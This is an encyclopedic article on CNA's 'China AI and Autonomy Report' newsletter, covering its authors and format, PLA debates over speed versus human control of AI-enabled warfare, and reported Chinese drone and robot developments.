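# CNA's "China AI and Autonomy Report": a newsletter on Chinese military and civilian AI

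## What the newsletter is and who produced it

*The China AI and Autonomy Report* is an English-language newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI), drones and robots in the People's Republic of China (PRC). Its publisher is CNA, a US research organisation with close ties to the US Navy. Issue 1 came out on 2 November 2021, and CNA promised a new issue every two weeks. CNA's analysts read Chinese newspapers and government notices, along with a fair amount of Western and Hong Kong press, and summarised each story in a few paragraphs with the sources in endnotes. Military news usually comes first, but the newsletter also covers civilian uses of AI. One issue reports on both a high-altitude reconnaissance drone and a court case about facial recognition at the entrance to a housing complex in Suzhou.

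### CNA and its tie to the Navy

CNA describes itself as an independent, nonprofit research and analysis organisation. Its two parts are the Center for Naval Analyses, which advises the leaders of the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Department of Defense, and the Institute for Public Research, which works for civilian agencies on matters such as policing and epidemics. Outsiders often call the whole organisation the Center for Naval Analyses, as the Naval Postgraduate School does in *AI and Autonomy in Russia*, a notice about another CNA project.

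CNA specializes in operations research, which means measuring how people use the equipment they already have and working out how they could use it better. Philip Morse, CNA's founder, started the discipline in the United States during the Second World War. CNA has more than 500 analysts and places some of them with military commands around the world.

The Center for Naval Analyses is formally tied to the Navy by its legal status as a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a type of organisation that serves one government sponsor over a long period and takes on urgent questions at short notice. Of the 42 FFRDCs in the United States, CNA's is the oldest and the only one that serves the Department of the Navy. So the newsletter comes from people whose usual customers are American officers and defence officials, which probably explains much about which Chinese stories they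 chose to include.

It is less clear who paid for this newsletter. The front page of Issue 1 has a CNA document number and the words "Approved for Public Release", but no sponsor's name. In its report on Russian AI, a similar project, CNA (2021) gave a federal contract number and warned that the text did not necessarily represent the sponsor's opinion. The China newsletter may well have had the same kind of funding, but its front pages don't show whether it did.

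CNA has studied Chinese security affairs for over two decades, according to its *China Studies Program* page. The programme covers the Chinese armed forces, foreign policy, technology, strategic communications and economic statecraft (the use of trade and investment for political ends). Its analysts read Chinese and have lived, worked or studied in the Mandarin-speaking world.

### The authors

The earliest issues have no byline, but two CNA researchers, Kevin Pollpeter and Amanda Kerrigan, were probably involved from the start. CNA promoted their new report on the Chinese military and AI in Issue 1, and in Issue 5, of 16 December 2021, it pointed readers to a US Army podcast with both as guests.

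By Issue 12, of 7 April 2022, the front page listed Amanda Kerrigan, April Herlevi and Kevin Pollpeter as authors. Issue 13, two weeks later, listed the same three. The next issue of *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (Pollpeter, Herlevi and colleagues, 2022) added a fourth author, Patrick deGategno. Issue 21, of 25 August 2022, listed only Pollpeter and Kerrigan. The bylines cover whole issues, so a reader can't tell who wrote which item.

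Kevin Pollpeter is best known for work on China's space programme, according to his CNA biography, but he had followed military AI for years. An older CNA biography lists his expertise as "Autonomy, AI and Drones, Defense Technology, China" and records that in February 2017 he spoke on a panel that covered unmanned and AI weapons, at a hearing on China's advanced weapons. April Herlevi specialises in Chinese foreign and security policy, especially the economic means by which the PRC acquires technology, according to her CNA biography. She had earlier worked for the Department of Defense and the US Agency for International Development. While at CNA, Amanda Kerrigan studied the growth of China's AI sector and how people in the PRC perceive US military activity, according to her RAND biography.

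All three hold doctorates, in defence studies, international relations and China studies respectively. Their biographies mention no degree in computer science or engineering. They were strongest at reading Chinese sources and knowing which institution was behind a statement, a different skill from judging whether a new chip or algorithm works as its maker claims.

Two of the three have since left CNA. Kerrigan is now at RAND, another US research organisation. Pollpeter was still at CNA in April 2023 (US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2023), but in 2024 he was director of research at the China Aerospace Studies Institute, which is part of the Department of the Air Force (Air & Space Forces Association, 2024).

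### What an issue contained

Issue 1 opened with a "Spotlight", a two-page feature on the drones and unmanned boats at the Zhuhai Airshow, China's main aerospace exhibition. The rest appeared under "Other News", which began with military and national security, followed by AI policy and governance, industry, the AI workforce, self-driving cars, other unmanned vehicles, data and events. Some of these headings covered very little. For example, "Data" had one item, on Chinese self-driving companies' trouble collecting enough data.

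Items begin with the news in a bold sentence. The authors then explain who published the original and where, and summarise it. Occasionally they add a sentence of context. In Issue 1, for example, they noted that the PRC often tries out a policy in a few localities before adopting it more widely. In the endnotes to later issues, they usually give an article's Chinese title beside an English translation, so a reader with some Chinese can trace the original.

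By Issue 3, of 18 November 2021, the newsletter had dropped the Spotlight and added a section called "Future Warfare", which held one article from the website of the PRC's Ministry of National Defense. The heading returned in Issue 5, and the section grew. It has three articles in Issue 12 and five in Issue 14, all from the armed forces' own newspaper, which fill roughly half the space before the endnotes. In Issue 20, of 11 August 2022, the equivalent section is called "Intelligent Warfare". The newsletter began as a general news digest with an airshow on the front, but within six months it was giving much of its space to Chinese officers' views on future warfare. Issues 12, 14 and 20 all open with a section on Ukraine.

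### How long it ran

CNA kept to its two-week schedule fairly well, at least until August 2022. It started faster than scheduled, with only 16 days between Issues 1 and 3. After Issue 5 it took a holiday break, then published Issue 6 on 13 January 2022. That issue was longer than usual because it also covered news from the break. Issue 12 came out exactly twelve weeks later, averaging one issue every two weeks. Between Issue 14 in May and Issue 20 in August, CNA fell two weeks behind.

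It is harder to establish when the newsletter ended. In June 2026, CNA's index page for it still described a "biweekly newsletter" in the present tense, but the page's text did not list any issues. This is weak evidence that the newsletter was still coming out, because the description is almost word for word the one printed at the foot of Issue 20 in 2022, and nobody seems to have revised it. A footnote in the June 2023 issue of *Intersections*, another CNA newsletter, is better evidence, as it cites the China AI and Autonomy Report with the dates "2021–2022". The footnote does not announce that the newsletter had ended, but its writers worked at CNA and would presumably have known if the newsletter was still appearing in 2023.

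*Intersections* covers some of the same news as the older newsletter but has a different subject. It comes from CNA's China and Indo-Pacific Security Affairs Division, where Herlevi works and Kerrigan used to work. CNA describes it as covering how the PRC acquires foreign technology and the risks this creates for American defence manufacturing. The June 2023 issue includes AI news of the kind the older newsletter carried, such as China's draft rules for generative AI and a government initiative to use AI in scientific research. But it has no section on Chinese military thought, and it refers readers to the older newsletter for more on China's AI ecosystem. CNA does not present *Intersections* as a replacement, and its list of newsletters calls it a "limited-series" digest. By September 2025 it had nevertheless reached Issue 15, which CNA Talks (2025), the organisation's podcast, recommended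 as further reading for an episode with Herlevi as a guest.

CNA had a biweekly newsletter on AI in Russia well before it had one on China. Issue 5 of *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) came out on 1 July 2020, and Issue 23 on 8 October 2021, less than four weeks before the China newsletter began. The two newsletters have similar contents. An October 2021 issue of the Russia newsletter has sections on governance, military affairs, companies, education and international collaboration, plus a "Spotlight" on drones. The China team probably borrowed from their colleagues, but this is a guess, since CNA did not mention the Russia newsletter when it introduced the China one. The Russia project's researchers worked closely with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Defense Department's central AI office, according to CNA's overview, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*.

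### Some terms for the reader new to the subject

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the whole of China's armed forces, including the navy and air force. It formally belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, not the state. Most of the newsletter's material on future war comes from the PLA's official newspaper, the *PLA Daily*. Many of the articles there are opinion pieces by officers and researchers at military schools and institutes. They tend to recommend changes, such as training personnel differently or setting up software security centres. An officer who urges the PLA to do something is usually describing what it does not yet do, or does not do enough, so it would be a mistake to read these articles as accounts of what Chinese forces can do now.

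The recurring idea in these articles is "intelligentized warfare". "Intelligentized" translates the Chinese *zhinenghua*, which means roughly "made intelligent". The newsletter never adopted a standard translation, and the endnotes to Issue 14 translate the term as "intelligent" in one title and "intelligentized" in another.

PLA writers think of modern war as a series of stages. Mechanised war depends on tanks, ships and aircraft, and on how many of them each side has. The next stage is information-based or "informatized" war, in which the advantage goes to the side that best connects its sensors, commanders and weapons. In the intelligentized stage, AI takes over part of the work of recognising targets, weighing options and steering weapons. A *PLA Daily* article in Issue 20 argues that neither the size of a force nor the amount of its equipment will decide future wars, so the PLA has to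 stop thinking and training at the mechanised level. Its author is Zeng Haiqing, a name that also appears on the "Future Warfare" article in Issue 3.

The second and third stages, informatized and intelligentized warfare, overlap. In an article in Issue 12, three PLA researchers compare a modern fighting force to a human body, with networks as the skeleton, data as the blood, cloud computing as the nerves, the electromagnetic spectrum as the eyes and ears, and algorithms as the brain. The newsletter's headline describes this as informatized warfare, but the researchers write of "intelligentized advantages" when they discuss algorithms. The second stage is probably best understood as the networks and data infrastructure, and the third as the AI an army hopes to run on it.

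The "autonomy" in the newsletter's title is the extent to which a machine can carry out a task without a person directing each step. An unmanned system is an aircraft, ground vehicle, boat or submarine with nobody aboard, though a person may be steering it remotely the whole time. For example, Issue 3 describes Liu Hao, a drone pilot in a PLA Navy regiment, whose aircraft was "downed" in an exercise because he hadn't allowed for what the opposing side might do. By contrast, the maker of the FH-97, a combat drone covered in Issue 1, advertises it as able to operate fully autonomously even where an enemy denies it outside support. A vehicle can also be autonomous with someone inside it. When Beijing issued its first driverless-taxi permits in April 2022, the rules still required a safety supervisor in the car, though no longer behind the wheel.

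The newsletter covers all of these, often under one heading. The only story in the "Unmanned Systems" section of Issue 12 is about batteries rather than AI. It describes a drone that hovered for three hours and 12 minutes on a hydrogen-powered battery.

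## What PLA writers said about AI, command and human control

In Issue 1, CNA promoted *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study of 52 Chinese articles and how their writers pictured a war fought with AI. It is useful background for the essays that the newsletter later summarised. The sample runs from 18 October 2017, the day Xi Jinping told a Party congress that the PLA would speed up its "intelligentization", to 1 December 2020. The articles come from six outlets, with 69 percent from the *PLA Daily*. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest institute for military science, wrote more than a quarter of them.

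The writers agreed that AI would spread into every part of military work, from logistics to command, and take over some jobs from people. They also agreed that it would need data, algorithms and computing power, and 31 of the 52 articles discuss at least one of these. They agreed much less on other points. Most never defined intelligentized warfare, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had no official understanding of its fundamental attributes, which they thought the PLA would have to settle before it could write a doctrine. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021), published a few weeks earlier, also found that the PLA had not adopted a definition.

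The essays in the newsletter are part of an unfinished debate. Much of it is about how far commanders should delegate their work to machines. About 34 of the 52 articles discuss how people and machines would fight together.

### The argument from speed

PLA writers' main argument for giving machines more to do is that people are too slow. They borrow the "OODA loop" from the American air force officer John Boyd, who described combat as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The faster side can act again while its opponent is still working out what just happened. Computer networks already deliver information faster, and AI would speed up the rest of the cycle. Some of the writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample expected decisions in milliseconds.

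A more modest *PLA Daily* article that CNA summarised in Issue 5 predicts that AI will cut the loop to seconds. How fast a headquarters can make sense of information would then matter more than how fast the information arrives. Machines would gradually take the lead in carrying out operations, while people planned, made the final decisions and kept overall control. The article recommends that officers prepare by running large numbers of simulated battles and adjusting the algorithms as they go.

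Three *PLA Daily* authors, summarised by CNA in Issue 17, describe how AI would change command. Software would automatically collect and merge reports from many sources and take on supporting work in decisions, reducing the commander's workload. Plans would change continually as new data came in. Weapons would analyse the situation and respond on their own, using data from the command system and their sensors. The authors expect unmanned systems to replace people in some missions, especially very urgent or dangerous ones.

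Another article in the same issue goes further, drawing on "stigmergy", an idea about termites that a French biologist proposed in 1959. Termites work alone but produce results that look coordinated, and the article suggests AI could give weapons and units the same ability. When a target appeared, available forces would organize themselves to attack it and then disband. This would bypass the traditional chain of command, and CNA's summary doesn't mention anyone approving the attack.

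Speed is also a theme in PLA writing about the "winning mechanism", the PLA's term for whatever decides who wins a given kind of war. One proposed mechanism, from an article that CNA covered in Issue 6, is adaptation. A force would keep replacing the software in its existing aircraft and ships instead of waiting for new ones. It would learn from exercises and peacetime reconnaissance as well as from combat, and its AI systems could practise in simulation and improve without human involvement. The side that adapts fastest would keep extending its lead, so that "the strong get stronger and the weak get weaker".

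This isn't obviously right, since the losing side also learns lessons and usually has more reason to change. Other PLA writers have different answers. A researcher at the PLA's National Defense University, whose article CNA reported in Issue 5, called for more research on the winning mechanism without saying what it was, but expected it to include faster decisions. One writer in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample thought the "eternal winning mechanism" was the ability to strike first. This is worrying because, if both sides believe it, each has a reason to attack early in a crisis.

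### The argument for human command

Two researchers at the PLA's Army Command College made a detailed case for keeping people in charge, which CNA summarised in Issue 7. They discuss four relationships. The first is between manned and unmanned systems, with the machine in "front" and a person in the "back" who controls it, or at least watches and can step in. The second is between machine and human intelligence, with machines sensing, calculating and making simple judgements while people deal with complex situations. The third is between technology and people in winning wars, where they point to the PLA in Korea and the Taliban in Afghanistan, who both held out against better-equipped forces. The fourth is between benefit and risk. They warn that AI has no values to restrain it and might kill indiscriminately, and that a software error can spread further as an army links more systems together.

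The researchers name five things that machines cannot yet do in place of people: judge a situation, understand a commander's intent, decide on combat, deploy troops and handle the unexpected. These are almost exactly the "five incapables", the PLA's own list of what some of its officers are bad at. The overlap, which the newsletter didn't mention, makes the case for human command look weaker in practice than in theory. If officers struggle with these tasks, the PLA has an obvious reason to want machines that can help. Yet none of the 52 articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan read proposed using AI to make up for such weaknesses.

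Issue 6 has a different argument for human command. Three authors claim that the more AI an army uses in its command system, the more important human decisions become. They say some choices must always stay with people, including "who to fight, where to fight, and what goals to fight", because otherwise a war could keep escalating or get out of control. According to CNA, they would limit AI to analysing the situation and the major problems it raises. Their claim makes some sense, because if machines carry out orders very quickly and on a large scale, a badly chosen goal does more damage before anyone can correct it.

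In an article covered in Issue 17, an officer of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, quotes Xi Jinping as saying that "on the issue of winning war, humans are the decisive factor" and that this will never change. The officer traces this claim to the PLA's Marxist ideology, according to CNA's summary, and concludes that the armed forces must keep attending to morale, technical skill and political indoctrination.

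The PLA has long counted political indoctrination among its advantages, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan pointed out that AI could make it less important in battle. Because the PLA belongs to a political party, it has its own reasons for insisting that people decide wars, which affects how much weight to give Xi's sentence. The sentence is also compatible with almost any degree of autonomy, since people would still design the weapons and choose the war, so it is probably weak evidence of whether a PLA drone would need permission to fire.

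### Do the two arguments conflict?

PLA writers who stress speed are mostly discussing how to find targets, update plans and fire weapons, while those who stress human primacy are mostly discussing whether to fight, whom to fight and for what purpose. The *PLA Daily* article in Issue 5 combines both views, with machines leading operations and people making the final decisions. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found the same combination in most of their sample, with people firmly in command at the strategic level but with only limited control over machines at the tactical level.

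The writers disagree mainly about which decisions people should make themselves. One writer in the sample wanted commanders at every level to make decisions and issue combat orders personally, and thought total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race". Two others would have people choose the targets and assign the missions, then let the weapons scout, strike and check the damage by themselves. Both arrangements keep a human in command, but forces using them would fight very differently.

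Speed also makes the compromise harder to maintain. CNA reported in Issue 4 that a *PLA Daily* article argues unmanned systems need a "human in the loop", a person who must approve a machine's decision before it takes effect. Under the looser arrangement in Issue 7, an operator watches and can intervene, but the machine goes ahead unless someone stops it. If the whole process takes a few seconds, neither arrangement gives a person much time to think, and the "final decision" may amount to approving whatever the software recommends.

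A minority of PLA writers concluded that AI would replace people in making decisions. One cited the 2016 victory of Google's AlphaGo program over the Go champion Lee Sedol and predicted that AI would take people "out of the loop". The writer expected the roles to reverse, with people supporting decisions made by machines.

Among the arguments for the human side, Xi's claim is meant to hold forever. The Army Command College researchers argue partly from what AI could not do in January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT, and that part of their case weakens as AI improves.

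### What the PRC has told other governments

On 13 December 2021, the PRC's arms control ambassador, Li Song, presented a position paper on regulating military uses of AI to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons. CNA put the paper at the top of Issue 5 and described it as the country's first on the subject. The paper says that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that no country should use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. It also objects to "overstretching the notion of national security", which is probably a complaint about American restrictions on Chinese technology companies.

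How strict the sentence on human control is depends largely on what counts as control. In a 2018 paper to a UN expert group, the PRC showed interest in banning only weapons that operate with no human control at all. Pollpeter and Kerrigan judged that such a ban would permit the vast majority of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The passages that CNA quoted from the 2021 paper don't rule out the same narrow reading, which would let machines run operations as long as people set the goals.

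In January 2022 Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the PRC's foreign ministry, suggested that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council discuss AI alongside nuclear weapons, CNA reported in Issue 6. In September 2026 the PRC and the United States agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026).

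Xi and Donald Trump then met in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). His exact words were slightly narrower, ruling out AI that is "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*), which leaves open what counts as major. According to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

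Bessent's version is close to the position most PLA writers had already reached, in which people keep the largest decisions. The writers disagree about the smaller ones.

### Cognitive warfare

The newsletter's other recurring subject is "cognitive warfare", by which PLA writers mean efforts to change what an opponent's soldiers, leaders or public perceive, believe and are willing to do. In Issue 4 CNA summarised an article on it by Chen Dongheng of the Academy of Military Sciences, whose essays also appear in the 2021 sample. Chen starts from the premise that people base their judgements and decisions on information, and that "data can be manipulated" and "'truth' can be shaped". Chen thinks AI is better than people at deception, partly because it can keep sending out huge amounts of true and false information, and that the side with faster and more precise algorithms would have the advantage.

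A *PLA Daily* article in Issue 5 gets into methods. CNA's summary promises four and lists three:

- confusing the enemy with a mixture of real and false information, usually early in a conflict
- misleading countries, armies or people so that they act in ways that help the attacker
- breaking the will to fight by working on the minds of key individuals

According to the article, the internet is so useful for this because an attacker can see how an audience reacts, play on what it already believes and adjust the message.

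By Issue 17 the idea had become very broad. Another researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences counts trade sanctions, economic blockades and attacks on an enemy's financial system as part of it. In CNA's summary, possible participants range from government bodies and news media to actors, doctors, teachers and ordinary internet users, "as long as they can communicate with the outside world". The same researcher wants large numbers of specialists in psychology, law, journalism and computing.

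Propaganda is one tool of cognitive warfare and works by telling people things, but a cognitive attack can also corrupt the data they rely on. A cyber attack is a way of getting into a computer system, and its purpose determines whether it belongs to cognitive warfare. Hacking a radar to switch it off so that bombers can get past is an ordinary cyber attack, but feeding the radar false aircraft so that the commander sends fighters the wrong way is cognitive warfare, because the target is the commander's judgement.

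PLA writers don't always keep to this distinction. One writer in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample cited a drone attack on a Russian air base in Syria, where Russian troops used electronic warfare to take control of six of the 13 drones. The writer called this a prototype of "attacking the mind and controlling the brain", although the Russians took over only machines. Two writers discussed using brain-wave technology to "inject" thoughts into people, and one repeated unnamed media reports that the United States had used a brain-control weapon on insurgents in Iraq in 2007. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warned that opinions in these outlets may not match what the technology can do.

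PLA writers evidently see cognitive warfare as a threat to the Party's hold on the Chinese public as well as a weapon to use abroad. The article in Issue 5 says the United States is using the internet to divide Chinese citizens from their government, and the researcher in Issue 17 accuses "some Western countries" of instigating "color revolutions" (popular uprisings against governments).

### What lasted and what changed

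*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), covers a later period of the same debate. It draws on more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 and on public statements by senior officers. It uses the *PLA Daily* but relies heavily on 16 academic journals, such as *Tactical Missile Technology*. Engineers writing for journals tend to be more technical than officers writing for a newspaper, so the choice of sources may explain some of the differences from CNA's material.

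Speed is still AI's main attraction for these writers, who now talk mostly about the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Zeng Haiqing, whose name is on the articles in Issues 3 and 20 and who is now identified as a major general, writes of "instant kills" and a shorter OODA loop. Two authors from an air defence brigade describe a system in which software matches each target on a list to a suitable weapon, much as a taxi app assigns drivers. The system would complete the kill chain "autonomously", and the passage that Wang and colleagues translate includes no step where a person approves the strike.

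PLA writers also still believe in human judgement, but in a more practical way. "No matter how good the violin is," the *PLA Daily* wrote in June 2025, what matters is the skill of the player. An author at the Nanjing Army Command College argues that AI cannot take responsibility, so its users have to know its limits and ask it the right questions. The writers covered in the newsletter tended to argue that humans were decisive. PLA writers are now proposing training courses and better ways of presenting options to commanders. They also worry about AI "hallucinations", in which a system makes things up, and "information cocoons", in which officers see only what the software shows them.

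The writers in the 2021 sample were already worried about data, and knew that false data could fool an AI system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* and found experts concerned about data, sensors, testing and whether they could trust AI at all.

Wang and colleagues gave cognitive warfare less space in the RAND study because earlier research had covered it, and concentrated on kill chains and logistics instead. They note that the PLA literature on cognitive warfare is already considerable, so the smaller coverage doesn't mean the PLA lost interest. In 2021, Pollpeter and Kerrigan thought cognitive warfare might bring a larger role for the Strategic Support Force, which handled space, cyber and psychological operations, but the PLA dissolved that force in April 2024.

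It is less clear how far the PLA has put any of this into practice. Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies. Much of the theory concerns faster decision loops and groups of AI systems working together, but they found only conceptual discussion of these in PLA publications and no concrete results.

Wang and colleagues also found little about escalation or about AI systems acting outside human control. Pollpeter and Kerrigan had noticed a similar gap in 2021, when none of the writers they studied discussed how a first strike might escalate a war. But writers in Issue 6 feared that machines could make a war spiral out of control, and researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warned in 2024 that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. The 2024 warning, however, is about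 what the United States might do, and a PLA officer could accept it without doubting the PLA's own plans. Wang and colleagues could not tell why they found so little. PLA researchers may not be interested in these risks, may discuss them only in classified journals, or may be leaving them to civilians.

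## What it reported on drones, robots and civilian AI policy

In 2020 Xi Jinping told students at the air force's aviation university that drones were "profoundly changing war scenarios" and that the PLA should train drone pilots faster, according to *Artificial Intelligence Technology and China's Defense System* (2022). Most issues of CNA's newsletter covered unmanned systems. Some items described a model on an exhibition stand, some a first flight, and others a machine that troops were already using. CNA didn't separate these categories, and a reader who treats them alike will probably overestimate what the PLA had in 2022.

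### Displays

The Zhuhai Airshow of autumn 2021 had more than 100 aircraft, along with unmanned boats and ground vehicles. The FH-97 drew the most attention of its maker's drones, CNA reported in Issue 1. Its advertised combat radius, the distance it can fly out on a mission and still return, was 1,000 kilometres, and it could supposedly loiter for six hours. It looks a lot like the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an experimental American drone designed as a "loyal wingman", which escorts a crewed fighter and is cheap enough to risk losing. The figures come from publicity and press reports, and the resemblance to the Valkyrie doesn't show how good the FH-97's software is.

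The maker was the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned group that normally builds missiles, rockets and satellites. Another state-owned group, the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), would normally make drones. CNA took CASC's move into drones as a likely sign that the PLA thought them important and that the government was at least tacitly allowing competition.

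AVIC brought a mockup of the GJ-11, a stealthy strike drone, with four small bombs in one of its two weapons bays. It also showed the WZ-8, a rocket-powered reconnaissance drone that a bomber carries into the air. Norinco, a state-owned maker of ground weapons, showed tracked vehicles, including one that could carry a 30 mm cannon. Yunzhou, a private company, exhibited boats that could supposedly work in groups and make their own decisions.

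Companies at arms fairs use words like "autonomous" loosely. In February 2022 a Shenzhen company took a surveillance drone called the Thunderbird to an arms fair in Abu Dhabi. CNA found that the claim that the drone had a "fully autonomous" mode came from the company's own website, and the claim that it had onboard AI came from an online forum.

### Launches and tests

Issue 4 covered a drone-carrying catamaran. Photographs online appeared to show its launch ceremony in May 2021, but did not show drones flying from it. It resembled a model displayed at the Zhuhai airshow, which had room for five drone helicopters on its flat foredeck. CNA called it a "mini aircraft carrier for drones", but the sign at the airshow described its role as playing the enemy in training. According to the US defence website The War Zone, it could imitate a hostile drone swarm and might also point to an offensive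 capability.

In Issue 16, CNA reported a Chinese laboratory's claim to have developed the first unmanned vessel that could launch other unmanned systems. The ship is the 290-foot *Zhu Hai Yun*, which can carry "dozens" of drones, boats and submersibles for ocean research, according to *CSSC Launches World's First "Drone Carrier"* (The Maritime Executive, 2022). *Meet Zhuhaiyun, the Chinese Navy's New Autonomous Ship* says the ship released and recovered all its drones in its final trials. Despite that title, the ship belongs to a laboratory at Sun Yat-sen University, though its listed tasks include patrolling as well as mapping and taking samples.

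In August 2022 CNA reported the maiden flight of the AR-500CJ, an unmanned helicopter designed to take off from ships. It was still at an early stage, and AVIC hoped it would pass its technical appraisal in 2023. Tests can also come years after a drone's first flight. The FH-95, an electronic warfare drone, passed a performance test in the summer of 2022, but it had first flown in 2017 and its maker had delivered it to a "key client" in 2019, according to the Global Times report that CNA summarised. CNA's summary doesn't name the client, so the delivery isn't proof that the PLA had the drone.

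### Exercises and service

In June 2022 state television showed an unarmed "robot dog" at an amphibious landing exercise run by an army infantry college. It was working with an unmanned weapon station and soldiers who seemed to be clearing a building. A day later a social media account posted what it said was a state television clip of another robot dog firing a rifle at targets on a range. CNA covered both clips in Issue 17 and called the second "purported". The first clip is decent evidence that a military college was experimenting with robot dogs, but neither clip shows that ordinary units had them.

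The same issue reported that a navy video of fighters practising take-offs and landings showed seven drones on the flight deck of the aircraft carrier *Shandong*. The War Zone thought one might be a CW-20, a commercial model that takes off vertically, weighs no more than 25 kilograms and can fly for six hours. CNA gives its control range as both 28 miles and 35 kilometres, which don't match. An unnamed expert in the Global Times suggested that such drones could carry goods between ships or help with searches. A commentator on state television said that naval air combat would change greatly "once 'swarming' drones are carrier-borne".

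The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Survey of PRC Drone Swarm Inventions* refers to Chinese press reports of drones "capable of launching and swarming" from the *Shandong*. The reports in Issue 17 support a much weaker claim, since the drones were parked. In August, CNA provided better evidence that the navy used them, citing *Aviation Week* as saying that the CW-20 and another light drone were in use on navy ships.

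The evidence of being in service is strongest for the WZ-7. CNA reported in Issue 3 that Janes, a British defence intelligence company, believed it to be the air force's main high-altitude reconnaissance drone and dated its service to 2018 or earlier. During an exercise, the WZ-7 found traces of targets and sent the information to a command post, which helped fighters to break through and attack. The PLA's English-language website described this as significant progress. The capability is useful, but the account describes people at the command post using information the drone collected, and nothing in it involves AI.

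Some of the most convincing reports are about routine jobs, which need little autonomy and which an army has little reason to exaggerate. A six-rotor commercial drone that could carry five kilograms brought supplies, and once a birthday cake, to soldiers in the mountains. Border troops in Xinjiang used drones with loudspeakers to warn off people trying to cross. In an exercise in Yunnan, the Airborne Corps used one drone to deliver 50 kilograms of ammunition and a larger one to carry away a "wounded" soldier, according to Issue 6.

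Iraq lost eight of its 20 CH-4B armed drones, another CASC model, in the first few years and grounded the rest for lack of spare parts, according to a Shephard Media report that CNA covered in Issue 9. Algeria lost three within months. Poor training or maintenance can cause crashes, as can faults in the aircraft, but Jordan put its CH-4Bs up for sale in under two years. Algeria still agreed to buy six of the larger CH-5, as CNA had reported two weeks earlier. Low prices and a US policy of selling armed drones only to close partners probably explain much of the demand for these drones.

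### Flying drones with crewed aircraft

Issue 6 has the newsletter's clearest account of how a drone and a crewed aircraft might work together. It comes from an article by Xinhua, the state news agency, which said that true interoperability was not yet achievable but offered three ways to coordinate the two aircraft. All three depend on a "rear area control system", presumably on the ground.

1. The rear control system flies the drone and runs its sensors and weapons. The drone sends images and other data to the crewed aircraft, and the two can attack together, but the crew controls no part of the drone.
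2. The rear control system still flies the drone, but the crew can operate its sensors and weapons. Someone on the ground steers while the crew points the camera and fires the missile.
3. The rear control system launches the drone and then hands it over. The crew controls its flight, sensors and weapons, while the rear control system monitors the mission and can take the drone back if necessary.

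Each step down this list gives the crew more to do. A fighter pilot can look at pictures from a drone, but would find it hard to also fly a second aircraft and aim its weapons during a battle. This is why a two-seat version of the J-20, China's stealth fighter, attracted so much interest when images of it appeared online in late 2021. Wang Ya'nan, the editor of a Beijing aerospace magazine, told the Global Times that the second crew member could control "loyal wingman" drones, and that AI might eventually replace this person.

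The idea makes sense, but it was speculation. The J-20's chief designer, Yang Wei, had said only that a two-seat version, if there were one, would not be a trainer. CNA pointed out that the second crew member could instead manage the aircraft's own weapons, as on the American F-15E. In Issue 8, an analyst on state television again suggested that a J-20 could control drones. This shows that the idea was popular with commentators, but it adds no evidence about the aircraft.

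The weak point in all three arrangements is the radio link, which an enemy can jam. PLA writers covered in Issue 5 wanted drones at sea that could carry on after losing contact. A simpler answer is to have the drone fly home, as one does after being jammed in a PLA training video described in Issue 10. The video includes a warning that the drone's route back could reveal the operator's location. A drone that can finish its mission alone avoids that problem, but nobody can stop it once contact is lost.

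### What became of them by 2026

The GJ-11 seems to have a naval version, the GJ-21. In February 2026 *PLA Watch*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, discussed social media photographs that appeared to show the GJ-21 on the deck of the amphibious assault ship *Sichuan*. The photographs suggest more progress than an exhibition mockup would, but like the *Shandong* video, they don't establish that the aircraft can operate from the ship routinely.

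Morris and Gao (2025), in *PLA Watch*, described the PLA's growing use of robots, including armed four-legged ones, and its plans for humanoids. They also reported a live-fire show in Inner Mongolia in which Norinco used unmanned systems to act out the seizure of a border area in six phases. Norinco sells these systems, so its show, like the airshow displays, is weaker evidence of military use than a joint exercise with Pakistan. Troops in that exercise used drone swarms, loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it) and bomb disposal robots, according to the Center for China Analysis' *PLA Watch* (2025).

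Drones have also become a concern at every level of the force. Narang (2025), in an Indian monograph on Chinese military drones, examined how the PLA's Western Theater Command equips its units, from battalions up to the theatre command. These units may not be able to use everything they have. In a study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, Caroline Tirk and Eli Tirk warned against assuming that integration and readiness were keeping pace with the technology, FlightGlobal reported.

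### Why a military newsletter covered civilian AI

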